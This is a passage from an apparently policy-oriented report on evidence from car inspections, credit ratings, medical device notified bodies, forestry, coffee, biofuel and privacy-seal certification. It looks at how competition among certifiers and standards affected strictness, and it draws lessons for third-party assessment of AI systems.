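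Barahona and colleagues used 15 million inspections of cars at least ten years old to compare the same cars and firms before and after a rival arrived. Existing firms became nearly 10 percentage points more likely to pass a car on emissions and safety checks combined. For emissions alone, the pass rate rose from about 90% to 95%, so stations turned away half as many polluting cars. The increase was largest where the rival ended a monopoly. It began at least six months before the rival opened, which suggests that firms were building a reputation for easy passes. When the researchers applied the New York method to Santiago, where many stations compete, they found almost no effect there either.

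They also found that air pollution rose by about 20% in markets with a new competitor. Laxer tests may not explain all of such a large rise, because the government had added firms mainly where the number of cars was growing. Accidents did not increase, perhaps because drivers who learn that their brakes are faulty have them repaired even when the car has passed.

A stricter standard does not help much if the same garages apply it. In *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, Pierce and Snyder studied a state that tightened its emissions limits. More than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed as soon as the change took effect.

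AI assessment is most like car inspection when outsiders are harmed. An employer that buys ranking software loses little when it wrongly rejects older applicants, much as drivers are barely affected by their own car's exhaust. The Chilean result is especially relevant to frontier models because few firms can assess them. Going from one competent assessor to two might do more damage than going from 10 to 11. But unlike drivers with an emissions test, AI companies also show their certificates to customers, some of whom want to know whether the product is good.

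### Fitch and the corporate bond market

A credit rating agency grades how likely a company or bond is to default, from AAA at the top to D. The company that issues the bond usually pays for the rating, but investors care whether it is accurate because they lose money if a highly rated bond defaults.

Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) long dominated credit ratings. Then a third agency, Fitch, expanded. In the median industry, it issued fewer than one in ten ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others, so *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) could compare how the two older agencies' ratings changed in each.

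Becker and Milbourn found that ratings became less informative where Fitch had a larger market share. In industries where Fitch had about 13% of the market, companies that S&P rated speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies it rated investment-grade. Where Fitch had about 31%, they were 2.2 times as likely. The sample contained 186 usable defaults, so the exact ratios are uncertain. But the link between ratings and bond yields, which they measured on more than 100,000 trades, also weakened by about a third over the same range.

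Ratings also rose. When Fitch's share increased by 14 percentage points, between one in nine and one in five companies received a one-step upgrade. The effect was larger for heavily indebted companies, which have the most to gain from a good rating.

Certification shopping can't easily explain these results. Moody's and S&P rate almost all public corporate bonds in the United States, whether or not the issuer pays, so a company could add a Fitch rating but couldn't suppress the other two ratings. Becker and Milbourn think that competition made a good reputation less profitable and so less worth protecting. If they are right, requiring AI assessors to publish failed assessments would stop developers from hiding bad results but wouldn't fully restore the assessors' incentive to be strict.

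It is uncertain how much of the rise in ratings Fitch caused. Becker and Milbourn checked whether Fitch had grown fastest in booming industries and found no sign of it. However, Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, paid more attention to unobserved differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings.

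The result may also depend on which agency is the newcomer. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* examines ratings of governments from 2000 to 2016. S&P's and Moody's ratings were higher after Fitch gained market share but lower after DBRS, a smaller agency, gained share, even though DBRS itself seems to have been rather lenient. Increased regulatory pressure made agencies less inclined to inflate ratings to win business.

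Bond ratings are an imperfect comparison for AI certification because an agency can rate a public company from its published accounts, without the company's consent. Outsiders can test a chatbot through its public interface, but they can't inspect the training data or internal safety controls unless the developer gives them access. A certifier that depends on its client for information is in a weaker position, as the market for more complex securities showed.

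### Two AAA ratings for the same security

A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) is a security that a bank builds from a pool of loans or bonds and divides into slices. The most senior slice has first claim on the income, so it can get an AAA rating even if some of the loans are poor. Before the 2007–2009 financial crisis, banks wanted the AAA slice to be as large as possible.

The agencies needed the bank's data to rate a collateralized debt obligation (CDO). A bank that disliked a proposed rating could pay a small fee to end the contract and keep the rating secret. These conditions made shopping easy, but in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013) suspected a worse problem called catering, in which an agency changes its opinion to keep the client.

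Griffin and colleagues looked at 2,790 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007 and found that the odds of a formal default event were about a third as high for those rated by only Moody's or only S&P as for those rated by both. If the banks had merely shopped among honest agencies, a security with an AAA from both should have been safer than one with a single AAA. Investors seem to have believed it was, since they accepted yields about 0.05 percentage points lower on CDOs with both ratings.

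The researchers then obtained the assumptions both agencies had used for 716 CDOs. On the same deal, the agencies' estimates of how likely the loans were to default differed by 30% on average, and their estimates of how correlated the defaults would be differed by 57%. Yet the final ratings nearly always matched. In the wider sample, when both agencies rated a slice and at least one gave it AAA, both gave AAA to 96% of the slices by value.

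The agencies reached the same answer by departing from their own models. Suppose Moody's model supported an $800 million AAA slice of a $1 billion deal, and S&P's supported only $700 million. Based on the pattern Griffin and colleagues found, S&P would approve about $70 million more than its model justified. If the two figures were reversed, Moody's would exceed its model's figure by about $35 million.

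A typical increase in S&P's adjustment (one standard deviation) roughly doubled the odds of a later downgrade. If the agencies had made these adjustments for good reasons, such as a skilled manager running the deal, the adjusted deals should have held up well. During the crisis, S&P also tended to downgrade deals further than Moody's did when S&P had originally considered their loans riskier. The agencies apparently had useful doubts and set them aside when the bank was choosing whom to pay.

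Eric Kolchinsky, a former Moody's manager, told the official inquiry into the crisis that he had been able to refuse only one questionable CDO while he ran the team. The banker hired another agency and got two AAA ratings anyway.

Griffin and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out every innocent explanation. Few CDOs had a rating from only one of the two agencies, and those may have differed from the rest in ways the data don't capture. Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009), in *Credit Rating Crisis*, found the opposite pattern in a related market. Securities with a single rating were more likely to be downgraded, as one would expect from shopping. But their data ended in January 2008, before many of the worst downgrades, and covered the securities inside CDOs rather than the CDOs themselves. Shopping and catering probably both happened, since an agency has no reason to cater to a client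 that can't go to a competitor.

Rating CDOs is probably the closest of these cases to assessing advanced AI. In both, the product is complex, the assessor needs the client's data, and a few large clients provide much of the assessor's income. An AI assessor also has to make judgements that no formula can settle, such as whether a safeguard is "adequate". A developer could tell one assessor that another had already accepted its safety case, just as bankers could tell one rating agency about another's preliminary view.

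The worry has returned in finance, where *Insurers and private credit* (Gilmore, 2025) reports critics' concern that smaller rating agencies may be understating the risk of private loans that insurers hold. So far, bankers and journalists have raised this concern without the kind of evidence that exists for CDOs.

### Breast implants and an imaginary hip

European medical device makers also choose and pay their certifiers. EU law requires a certificate from a notified body for most devices that carry more than minor risks, and a certificate from any notified body lets the maker sell the device throughout the EU. Around 80 notified bodies certified devices in the early 2010s, and their competence varied widely.

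One of the largest certifiers, the German firm TÜV Rheinland, certified the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants. PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. TÜV Rheinland's auditors visited the factory repeatedly, but they announced their visits, and PIP's staff hid the evidence. The French regulator discovered the fraud in 2010 after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures. By then, hundreds of thousands of women had the implants.

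A French court convicted PIP's founder of fraud in 2013. TÜV Rheinland said PIP had deceived it too. French courts disagreed for years over whether TÜV Rheinland had been negligent, until appeal courts held in 2021 that it had. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that the old rules gave notified bodies no general duty to make surprise visits or test devices, but did require them to act on signs that a device might not comply.

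The PIP case is weak evidence about competition. PIP kept the same certifier for more than a decade, and a certifier with a monopoly might also have missed the fraud if it announced its visits. The case does show how little an audit of documents and procedures can reveal when a company is determined to lie. ISO/IEC 42001 audits share this weakness. An auditor who reads an AI developer's test reports but never runs a test has to trust that the developer tested the model it sells.

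An undercover investigation in 2012 examined certification shopping more directly. Reporters from the medical journal *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* invented a company that wanted to sell a metal hip implant in Europe. They based the design on a real implant that its maker had recalled because too many patients needed a second operation. They found notified bodies willing to take on the company, including a Czech one that indicated it would approve the design.

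The hip implant was fictitious, and the reporters stopped before anyone could issue a final certificate. They also didn't sample notified bodies at random, so the result doesn't show how a typical one behaved. But a manufacturer with a dangerous product needs only one lenient certifier, and with 80 to choose from, it has a fair chance of finding one.

The EU began to tighten its supervision in 2013 and replaced the old rules with a new regulation in 2017. Every notified body had to reapply for permission to work, and experts from other countries and the European Commission helped the national authority examine each one. Notified bodies must now visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years. The regulation also requires better clinical evidence and, for some of the riskiest devices, a review by independent experts.

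Many certifiers left the market or took years to qualify. Only about 20 had permission to certify under the regulation when it took effect in May 2021, a year later than planned. Manufacturers needed new certificates for thousands of devices already on sale. By October 2022, they had submitted 8,120 applications, and certifiers had issued 1,990 certificates.

Hospitals and manufacturers warned that useful devices would disappear because nobody had time to assess them. In 2023, the EU let many older devices stay on sale under their existing certificates until the end of 2027 or 2028 if their manufacturers met certain conditions. The number of notified bodies later rose to about 50, and in December 2025 the Commission proposed simplifying the rules again.

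It is hard to say how much safer the reform made devices, because the EU changed the standards, the certifiers and the supervision together and left no comparable group of manufacturers under the old system. The shortage is easier to interpret, since strict licensing removes weak certifiers quickly, while strong ones need years to hire and train enough staff to replace the lost capacity.

EU medical device certification is the closest legal parallel, because the EU's AI Act also relies on notified bodies. AI certification may be even more prone to shortages, because few people can test advanced models and developers compete to hire them. An AI developer may also change its model while the application is waiting, whereas a device maker rarely redesigns a hip implant that quickly.

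### A stricter newcomer in insurance

In 2002, the head of Moody's told American regulators that new rating agencies tended to attract clients by offering higher ratings. But S&P had recently entered a related market and attracted clients by offering lower ones.

For decades, one agency, A.M. Best, rated the financial strength of American insurers, or how likely they were to be able to pay customers' claims. S&P entered the market in the late 1980s. It had full ratings for only 25 property-liability insurers in 1992, but more than 250 by the end of the decade. *Information Effect of Entry Into Credit Ratings Market* (Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips, 2012) examines how S&P won these insurers as clients.

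A.M. Best, the incumbent rater, grouped insurers into broad grades, so the best insurer in a grade looked no safer than the worst. Suppose insurers with the same grade have between a 0.2% and a 1% chance of failing within a year, and customers assume 0.6% for all of them. An insurer whose true risk is 0.2% would gain from a second rating that separated it from the others. It would not pay for an easier rating, because that would put it back among weaker companies.

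Doherty and colleagues used public data to estimate each insurer's chance of becoming insolvent within a year. They found that an insurer had to be safer to get a given grade from S&P than to get a similar one from A.M. Best. The insurers that also bought an S&P rating were, on average, the better ones within each A.M. Best grade. A.M. Best responded to the competition by disclosing more information.

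Insurers chose whether to approach S&P, so the comparison depends on how well the researchers' statistical correction accounts for that choice. Investors also already knew S&P from the bond market, and an unknown agency with equally strict standards might have found no clients. S&P's ratings added information but did not replace those of A.M. Best, which still covered about 95% of insurers in 2000, compared with about 28% for S&P.

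A certifier can be strict even when its clients pay it, and it can be stricter than the government. Basten and Kartasheva's *Who monitors climate risk of financial institutions?* (2025) found that A.M. Best assessed insurers' exposure to natural catastrophes more adequately than American regulators' capital rules did, and that its ratings encouraged insurers to manage that risk better.

An AI vendor could be in the same position as the safer insurer. If most of its competitors have an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, getting one does little to set the vendor apart. A vendor whose agent rarely leaks data or follows hidden instructions might pay for a tougher test that its competitors would fail. This works only if customers know that the second certificate is tougher and care enough to pay more for a vendor that has it.

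### Why S&P was strict with insurers and lenient with banks

In both markets, S&P relied on fees from the companies it rated, so the method of payment alone can't explain its behaviour. The customers in the two markets needed ratings for different reasons. Companies that buy insurance may need the insurer to pay a large claim years later, so they usually insist on a high rating, and brokers often refuse to recommend an insurer that A.M. Best grades below A-. Many CDO buyers, however, needed an AAA label to satisfy rules about what they could hold, and a second agency's agreement made the label look more secure.

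Even within insurance, demand for strictness varies. Doherty and colleagues note that people insuring their homes and cars are less attentive to an insurer's financial strength. They have less reason to be, because state guarantee funds would cover much of their loss if the insurer failed.

| Market | What the client mainly wanted | How errors came to light | What a lenient certifier risked | What happened with competition |
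|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car inspections | A pass | Seldom, except through government checks | Its licence or concession | A small rise in pass rates in New York and a large one in Chile |
| Corporate bonds | A high rating that investors believed | Through defaults, often years later | Its reputation | Less informative ratings, with a disputed rise in their level |
| CDOs | The largest possible AAA slice | Through mass downgrades and defaults in the crisis | Its reputation | Agencies stretched their models to match each other |
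| Medical devices | Access to the EU market | Through injuries, inspections and journalists | Its permission to work, and sometimes damages | Some certifiers were willing to accept a dangerous design |
| Insurers | Proof of being safer than others with the same grade | Through insolvencies | Its reputation | The newcomer was stricter |

Public failures were only a limited check on lenient certifiers. Bond defaults are easy to see, yet the older agencies' ratings seem to have become less informative as Fitch grew. A default may come after the people who issued the rating have left, and it may look like bad luck, because even well-rated companies sometimes fail. Regulators have the most trouble when all certifiers are lenient. Barahona and colleagues point out that enforcement works less well when stations behave alike, because no station's pass rate stands out.

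Some AI errors will appear sooner than others. A vendor's customers may notice within days that a support chatbot invents refund policies, and they could compare how often chatbots with different certificates do this. A safeguard against biological weapons might be useless for years before anybody attacks it.

None of the certifiers in the table automatically paid for the losses when a client it had passed turned out to be bad. New York revoked the licences of 66 of its more than 11,000 inspection stations in 2010, so a lenient garage had a good chance of keeping its business. TÜV Rheinland spent years in court over PIP. We therefore can't infer from these markets how a certifier would behave if it insured its own clients, as the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company does for some of the AI agents it certifies. Such a certifier has its own money at stake, but only for the harms its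 policy covers and only up to the policy's limit.

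## Did rival standards weaken or strengthen one another?

The garages, rating agencies and notified bodies competed for clients but mostly sold the same kind of verdict. An AI vendor choosing between HITRUST and AIUC-1 is also choosing between sets of requirements, because each organisation writes its own. Such a scheme can attract clients by requiring less of them, or win buyers' trust by requiring more than its rival, which may then have to raise its own requirements.

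Forestry, coffee, biofuels and website privacy have all had competing standards, and researchers disagree about how the competition affected them. *Do Private Regulations Ratchet Up?* (Judge-Lord, Cashore and McDermott, 2020) attributes much of the disagreement to researchers measuring different things. It separates the range of issues a standard addresses, the share of those issues on which it sets a firm requirement (its "prescriptiveness"), and how demanding each requirement is. Suppose a forestry standard tells owners to have a policy on clear-cutting. Adding a limit of 40 acres per clear-cut would make the standard more prescriptive. Later reducing that limit to 20 acres would make it more demanding without adding a rule.

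How hard the auditors look is a separate matter again, and few studies of competing standards have measured it.

### Two labels for American timber

When governments failed to agree on a binding forest convention at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio, environmental groups turned to labels instead (Cashore, Auld and colleagues, 2007, *Can non-state governance 'ratchet up' global environmental standards?*). They and their allies founded the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) in 1993. To use its label, a forest owner must have an outside auditor check the land against rules on wildlife, water, workers and local communities.

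The American Forest & Paper Association, which represents timber and paper companies, answered in 1994 with the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI), which was friendlier to industry. European forest owners started a third scheme, now called PEFC, in 1999. PEFC endorses national schemes, including SFI, instead of writing one rulebook for everybody.

SFI began as a much weaker scheme than FSC, with member companies reporting on their own compliance. Environmental groups published comparisons of the two programmes and campaigned against shops that sold wood from old forests. Home Depot, a large timber buyer, promised in 1999 to prefer certified wood. SFI added outside audits, brought people from outside the industry onto its board and later separated from the trade association. Overdevest (2010) argued in *Comparing Forest Certification Schemes* that such public comparisons had pushed the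 industry's schemes towards FSC's standard.

The later period looks different. Judge-Lord and colleagues compared the American versions of FSC and SFI on 48 social and environmental issues between 2008 and 2016. Both programmes addressed much the same issues throughout and became more prescriptive, but FSC added firm requirements faster, so the gap between them grew.

FSC's new requirements were also more likely to cost forest owners money, while many of SFI's may have benefited them. As of 2016, FSC prohibited owners from converting forest to other uses, except in limited areas where this clearly helped conservation, while SFI had no specific policy on conversion. FSC required the free, prior and informed consent of Indigenous peoples, whereas SFI required only a written policy acknowledging a commitment to respect their rights.

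An AI scheme could grow in the same way. Each year it might add requirements, such as training staff on bias, keeping a register of complaints and publishing a statement of principles. If it never set a limit on how biased a product may be, a vendor with a biased product would find it no harder to pass.

A scheme can even become longer and easier to meet at the same time. *Inside the Velvet Glove* studies Towards Sustainable Mining, a Canadian mining industry programme that ran into trouble when companies began to gain less from taking part. The programme survived by lowering some aspects of its strictness ("hollowing") and strengthening others ("fortifying"). A single score for strictness would not have shown both changes.

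It is hard to say how much competition contributed to the changes in American forestry. For example, FSC and SFI both began to regulate carbon emissions in 2010, but Judge-Lord and colleagues can't tell whether one was reacting to the other or both to something else. Campaigners were pressing the whole industry during these years, and might have won some of the same rules from a single scheme.

The lenient forest certification schemes grew larger, but they did not drive out the strict one. Worldwide, PEFC covers roughly 300 million hectares and FSC roughly 160 million, with a good deal of land certified under both. In the United States, FSC and SFI together cover about a third of commercially harvested timberland, including most corporate-owned timberland. FSC probably survived because some large buyers and green-building programmes knew the difference between the labels. Hospitals play the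 same role in a model like Lerner and Tirole's when they insist on the stricter certificate.

Rivalry's effect on the forests is much less certain than its effect on the written rules. The American programmes have different rules but have had similar effects on chemical use and on the vegetation that owners leave beside streams. Landowners and auditors have considerable freedom in how they apply the rules. In Mexico, Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter (2018) compared FSC-certified forests with similar uncertified ones and found no evidence that certification had reduced deforestation. That finding has little bearing on American timberland, where deforestation is seldom the main problem, but it is a reason not to judge even the strictest scheme by its text.

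### Coffee schemes with a common minimum

Coffee has had more competing schemes than timber. Fairtrade began in the Netherlands in 1988 and guarantees farmers a minimum price. The Rainforest Alliance worked in conservation before it moved into coffee. UTZ grew out of a partnership between a Dutch coffee roaster and Guatemalan growers. Large roasters helped create 4C (the Common Code for the Coffee Community) in the 2000s as an entry-level code for ordinary farms. Starbucks and Nespresso wrote standards for their own suppliers.

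Reinecke, Manning and von Hagen (2012), in *The Emergence of a Standards Market*, found that these schemes converged on a set of basic social and environmental criteria. Beyond those, each kept a distinguishing feature, such as Fairtrade's minimum price. Without one, a scheme would have had trouble explaining to roasters why they should pay for it.

The schemes agreed on the basics but were not equally strict. Dietz, Auffenberg and colleagues (2018), in *The Voluntary Coffee Standard Index (VOCSI)*, scored the major schemes on 92 topics, including how they enforce their rules. UTZ, Fair Trade USA and the Rainforest Alliance scored highest. Nespresso, 4C and Starbucks were weaker, and the organic standards ranked low because they cover only a narrow part of sustainability.

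Some of the same researchers then studied the effects on farms. In *The Impact of VSS on Sustainable Coffee Production in Latin America* (2020), Dietz, Grabs and colleagues surveyed about 1,900 small coffee farmers in Honduras, Colombia and Costa Rica. They matched certified farmers with uncertified farmers of similar age, education and farm size, and compared them on 38 indicators, from income and child labour to soil erosion. Certification made no measurable difference on 63% of the indicators. Certified farmers did better on about a quarter and worse on about a tenth.

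The averages hide large differences between schemes. Farmers with both Fairtrade and organic certificates did better than their neighbours on 61% of the indicators, and those with Rainforest Alliance certificates did better on 55%. Farmers under 4C showed no difference from their neighbours on 80% of the indicators, as expected for an undemanding code. UTZ had one of the strictest rulebooks, but its farmers still showed no difference on 76%.

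Dietz and colleagues suggest that UTZ had grown too fast for its resources. The first farmers to join a scheme usually almost comply already. Later ones need more training and equipment, yet the money available for each farmer tends to fall as the scheme expands. In Honduras, the average UTZ group had 800 producers. The rules stayed strict, but many farmers had neither the help nor the extra income to follow them.

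The low-ranked organic standards may have done well for the opposite reason. A farm that has to give up synthetic fertiliser and pesticides must change its practices, and an inspector can check for empty fertiliser sacks. Still, the sample had only 47 farmers with both certificates, all in Honduras, where ordinary farms had more room for improvement. The Rainforest Alliance's results were also better there than in the other two countries. These percentages alone are therefore not enough to rank the schemes.

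The comparison is useful for AI mainly because it separates a scheme's requirements from its results. In this sample, UTZ became nearly as ineffective as 4C without dropping any requirements. The same could happen to an AI scheme that grows from 20 well-prepared vendors to 2,000 if its auditors have less time for each one.

Market shares in coffee favoured the easier schemes. By 2012, farms in at least one scheme grew roughly 40% of the world's coffee, with 4C covering the most. Buyers bought only about a third of that coffee as certified, so farmers often paid for certification without getting the higher price. Farmers tended to leave when they found they could earn similar amounts without following the rules, as several Rainforest Alliance and 4C groups in Dietz and colleagues' sample did.

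Buyers could also bypass the independent schemes. *The Rise of Buyer-Driven Sustainability Governance* (2017) describes the spread of company-owned standards and direct projects with farmers as alternatives to third-party certification. A roaster that finds the independent schemes too strict, too expensive or a poor fit can write its own rules and check its own suppliers. Large AI developers could do this even more easily, since they already publish their own safety frameworks.

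### Biofuel schemes with the Commission's approval

Timber and coffee labels are voluntary in the ordinary sense, but whether a biofuel counts under EU law depends on private certification. This makes biofuel certification the closest parallel to government-approved verifiers of AI.

A 2009 directive required each EU country to get at least 10% of its transport energy from renewable sources by 2020. Biofuels counted towards the target only if they were sustainable. For instance, they had to emit at least 35% less greenhouse gas than fossil fuels and could not come from crops grown on cleared forest or drained peatland. The European Commission left the checking to private schemes, which it recognised for five years at a time. The schemes authorised certifiers to audit farms, traders and refineries. By the end of 2015, the Commission had recognised 19 schemes.

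A fuel producer chose and paid both its scheme and its certifier. Member states had to accept a certificate from any recognised scheme and could not demand further evidence. Schemes could exceed the legal minimum, and some did. But if one scheme inspected every farm and another accepted farmers' signed declarations, a producer would get the same legal benefit from either, so it would have no reason to pay for the inspections unless its customers wanted them.

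The European Court of Auditors' *The EU system for the certification of sustainable biofuels* (2016) concluded that the system was "not fully reliable". The Commission approved schemes after reviewing their documents but did not supervise them afterwards. It could withdraw recognition from a scheme that seriously broke its own rules, but without supervision it was very unlikely to learn of the breach. The auditors could not find a website for one recognised scheme.

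The law required crops grown in the EU to meet the EU's environmental rules for farming. Of four schemes examined closely, only one had procedures to check this fully. The other three used incomplete checklists, accepted farmers' declarations or relied on government inspections whose results they could not see. One scheme's rules called for farm visits in certain circumstances, but its certifier's auditors never made any. A scheme in France had detailed rules to protect wetlands and peatlands, but certifiers struggled to apply them because the country had no accurate map of these areas.

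Schemes also responded differently when the law was unclear. The directive protected "highly biodiverse" grassland, but the Commission didn't define the term until December 2014. Three of the four schemes responded by forbidding farmers to convert any grassland. Three of the 19 recognised schemes left grassland out, and the Commission recognised them only in part. Authorities still counted these three schemes' certificates as if they covered grassland too. The strict schemes' clients had given up land that the other schemes' clients could plough, without gaining any advantage in return.

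Shopping between certifiers was easy too. A producer that one certifier had refused could go to another without fixing the problem. The new certifier was supposed to ask for the last audit report and the producer was supposed to hand it over, but nobody could make sure they did. If the two certifiers worked for different schemes, the second had no other way to see the report. The AI Act, by contrast, requires notified bodies to tell one another about refusals.

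The largest temptation to cheat involved fuel made from waste. The directive counted this fuel twice because it doesn't compete with food crops, so a 5% share of waste fuel could meet the whole 10% target. Biodiesel from used cooking oil therefore often sold for more than biodiesel from fresh vegetable oil, and a dishonest trader could profit by passing off fresh oil as used. Until at least 2014, schemes certified waste fuels without adequately checking where the waste came from. Traders could also try to have the same batch certified under two schemes.

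These findings concern the design of the system more than its results. The European Court of Auditors had no power to audit private schemes, so it couldn't test whether individual certificates were true. It did not estimate how much fuel was falsely certified or assess whether schemes had become laxer since 2011.

The EU has since changed much of what the auditors criticised. A 2018 directive required national authorities to supervise certifiers. Detailed rules issued in 2022 require producers to disclose their history with other schemes, which makes a refusal harder to hide. A central database that began operating in 2024 should make it harder to sell the same batch twice.

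Suspicions of fraud have still continued. In 2023, European producers complained about a surge of cheap biodiesel from China that was certified as waste-based but, they alleged, contained palm oil. The producers had a commercial interest in complaining, but their allegation is also hard to settle. Laboratory tests can't reliably distinguish waste oil from palm oil after refining, so detecting fraud depends on checks at the source. In 2025, the Commission drafted a measure to stop accepting waste-fuel certificates from ISCC, the largest scheme, for two and a half years.

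ISCC's size makes that threat hard to carry out, and the same would be true of an AI verifier that had certified most of the large developers. ISCC also won its position against a slower, more demanding competitor, the Roundtable on Sustainable Biomaterials, which gave environmental and social groups a large say in its rules. Ponte (2014), in *'Roundtabling' Sustainability*, argued that this careful process put the roundtable at a disadvantage because companies needed certificates quickly and could get them elsewhere.

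The FRONTIER Act's repeat assessments would provide some of the supervision that the biofuel system lacked. However, its licences, like the Commission's recognition, would begin with a review of a written plan. Connecticut's pilot is closer to the biofuel system because a pass from any approved verifier could be used as evidence in court.

### Privacy seals on websites

In the late 1990s, American websites could buy a seal to reassure visitors about their privacy. TRUSTe launched the best-known one in 1997, backed by companies that preferred private certification to government regulation. The Better Business Bureau, a long-established network that handles complaints about businesses, followed in 1999 with BBBOnLine. That year, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, endorsed such seals as an alternative to comprehensive privacy rules.

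TRUSTe and BBBOnLine charged similar fees, up to about $8,000 and $7,000 a year respectively, but BBBOnLine was harder to get. Applicants had to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints, and BBBOnLine evaluated them in detail. TRUSTe tended to rely on what applicants reported about themselves.

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, tested whether the seals identified trustworthy sites by comparing lists of seal holders with SiteAdvisor's ratings of about half a million popular websites. SiteAdvisor, a company on whose advisory board Edelman sat, used software to visit websites, give each one a fresh e-mail address and count the junk mail that arrived. It also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned them for spyware.

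| | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe's seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Edelman found that sites with TRUSTe's seal failed SiteAdvisor's tests more often than sites without it. The difference remained when Edelman compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail. A visitor who knew nothing else about a site should therefore have trusted it less if it had the seal. Edelman calls this adverse selection: a site with something to hide gains much more from a seal than a well-known shop does, so if the certifier barely checks, sites with something to hide will apply in greater numbers.

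The result for BBBOnLine is weaker than the table suggests. At the average rate, about seven of its 287 sites would have been untrustworthy. SiteAdvisor found three, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

TRUSTe's members also seem to have become worse over time. None of the 28 sites on its list in January 1998 was untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's later measure, compared with 1.8% in January 2000 and 3.4% in January 2006. (The 2006 figure is below 5.4% because it appears to include less popular sites.) Edelman had no old data on the sites' behaviour and assumed that those rated badly in 2006 had always been bad. The trend therefore shows that TRUSTe admitted more of these sites, but not when they began to misbehave.

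TRUSTe (2006) rejected an earlier version of Edelman's study. It said that 12% of applicants failed to earn its seal and that every successful applicant had to make changes first. It considered SiteAdvisor a useful monitoring tool but not an authority on privacy. It also said that one of the four bad sites Edelman had named was on its list only because of a database error, and pointed out that it had publicly expelled Gratis Internet before New York's attorney general sued the company.

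TRUSTe was right that SiteAdvisor measured something else, since TRUSTe's privacy rules did not restrict the software a site offered or the amount of e-mail it sent. One member's site, Maxmoolah.com, led to 485 messages a week at a test address. But most visitors wouldn't have known that the seal did not cover these things, just as a buyer may not know that an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not cover the safety of the model. TRUSTe's own reports were also hard to reconcile with rigorous checking. Edelman found that TRUSTe had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and had concluded that none required a member to change its practices.

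In November 2014, the FTC announced a $200,000 settlement with TRUSTe over a more basic alleged failure. TRUSTe had promised annual rechecks but, according to the FTC, skipped them in more than 1,000 cases between 2006 and January 2013. The FTC had recommended private seals in 1999, and it took 15 years to act against the largest of them.

By then, BBBOnLine's stricter privacy seal programme had closed to new applicants, apparently because so few sites had joined. It had issued only 631 certificates and had a backlog of applicants. BBBOnLine's second, easier seal had about 50,000 members, which were somewhat less trustworthy than those with the privacy seal.

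This looks like the outcome critics of competing AI schemes fear, but competition may not have been the main cause. Nobody has shown that TRUSTe relaxed its checks in response to BBBOnLine. TRUSTe might have done just as badly without a rival, since the sites it certified paid its fees, visitors rarely learned which site had sold their address, and TRUSTe seldom lost anything when its certifications were wrong. The case is better evidence that a strict certificate can fail to attract enough clients when buyers assume two seals mean the same thing.

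### How firm are these verdicts?

| Market | Classification | How firm |
|---|---|---|
| Forestry, 1990s and early 2000s | Upward convergence, as SFI moved towards FSC | Fairly firm for the rules, less so for competition as the cause |
| Forestry, 2008–2016 | Lasting difference, with both rulebooks rising | Firm for the American rules, weak for audits and forests |
| Coffee | Convergence on basics, lasting difference above them | Fairly firm for the rules, moderate for results on farms |
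| Biofuels | Lasting difference above a legal minimum that schemes often failed to check | Firm for the poor supervision, weak for any trend |
| Privacy seals | Decline | Fairly firm for TRUSTe, weak for competition as the cause |

None of the four is a clear case of downward convergence. Lenient schemes mostly kept their rules or added to them, but their checking was weak. Researchers can download old rulebooks but seldom get old audit files, so they are more likely to miss a decline in checking than a weakening of the rules.

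*Private regulation, public policy, and the perils of adverse ontological selection* (Grabs, Auld and Cashore, 2020) describes five schools of thought that draw different conclusions about private regulation from the same evidence because each focuses on a different aspect of it. For example, somebody who studies how organisations learn from one another will notice SFI's new audits, while somebody who studies corporate power will notice that its new rules cost companies little.

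The choice of cases introduces a further bias. Judge-Lord and colleagues followed two standards over eight years, which is possible only when both last that long. Imagine ten markets, each with a strict scheme and a lenient one. In five of them, buyers can't tell the two apart, and the strict scheme closes within three years. A study of long-lived rivals would cover only the other five markets and might conclude that strict schemes do well against lenient ones.

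Strict schemes are probably more likely than lenient ones to disappear before anyone studies them, because they cost more to run and need paying clients sooner. We know about BBBOnLine's privacy seal largely because Edelman happened to collect the data while it still had members. Some lenient schemes also disappear early because nobody believes them, and leaving those out of studies makes competition look worse than it is.

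Forestry and coffee are also unusual because both had well-funded campaigners who read the rulebooks, published comparisons and embarrassed famous brands. Few people would protest against a company's choice between two certificates for AI agents. Without such campaigners, the pressure to raise standards that Overdevest saw on SFI may never develop.

The Coalition for Health AI planned a national network of testing laboratories, but the plan collapsed before it could compete with the certificates that hospitals see today. Later comparisons of AI schemes could easily overlook it. A researcher who compares the surviving health AI schemes in 2036 will be able to read URAC's standards, and perhaps the CTA's, but will have no record of how strict the laboratories would have been.

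## How have competing schemes been brought together, and is AI following?

Rival forestry labels have stayed separate for more than 25 years, and coffee schemes came to share only their basic rules. Schemes have converged further where someone outside them had the power to insist on it. Supermarkets did this in food safety, financial regulators in sustainability reporting, Congress in organic farming, and a group of governments in computer security.

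### Supermarkets and food safety

After mad cow disease and other food scares, European supermarket chains such as Tesco, Sainsbury's and Albert Heijn wrote their own safety rules for suppliers in the 1990s. A factory that supplied three chains might have to pass three audits covering much the same things. In 2000, a group of chains set up the Global Food Safety Initiative (GFSI) to cut the number of audits.

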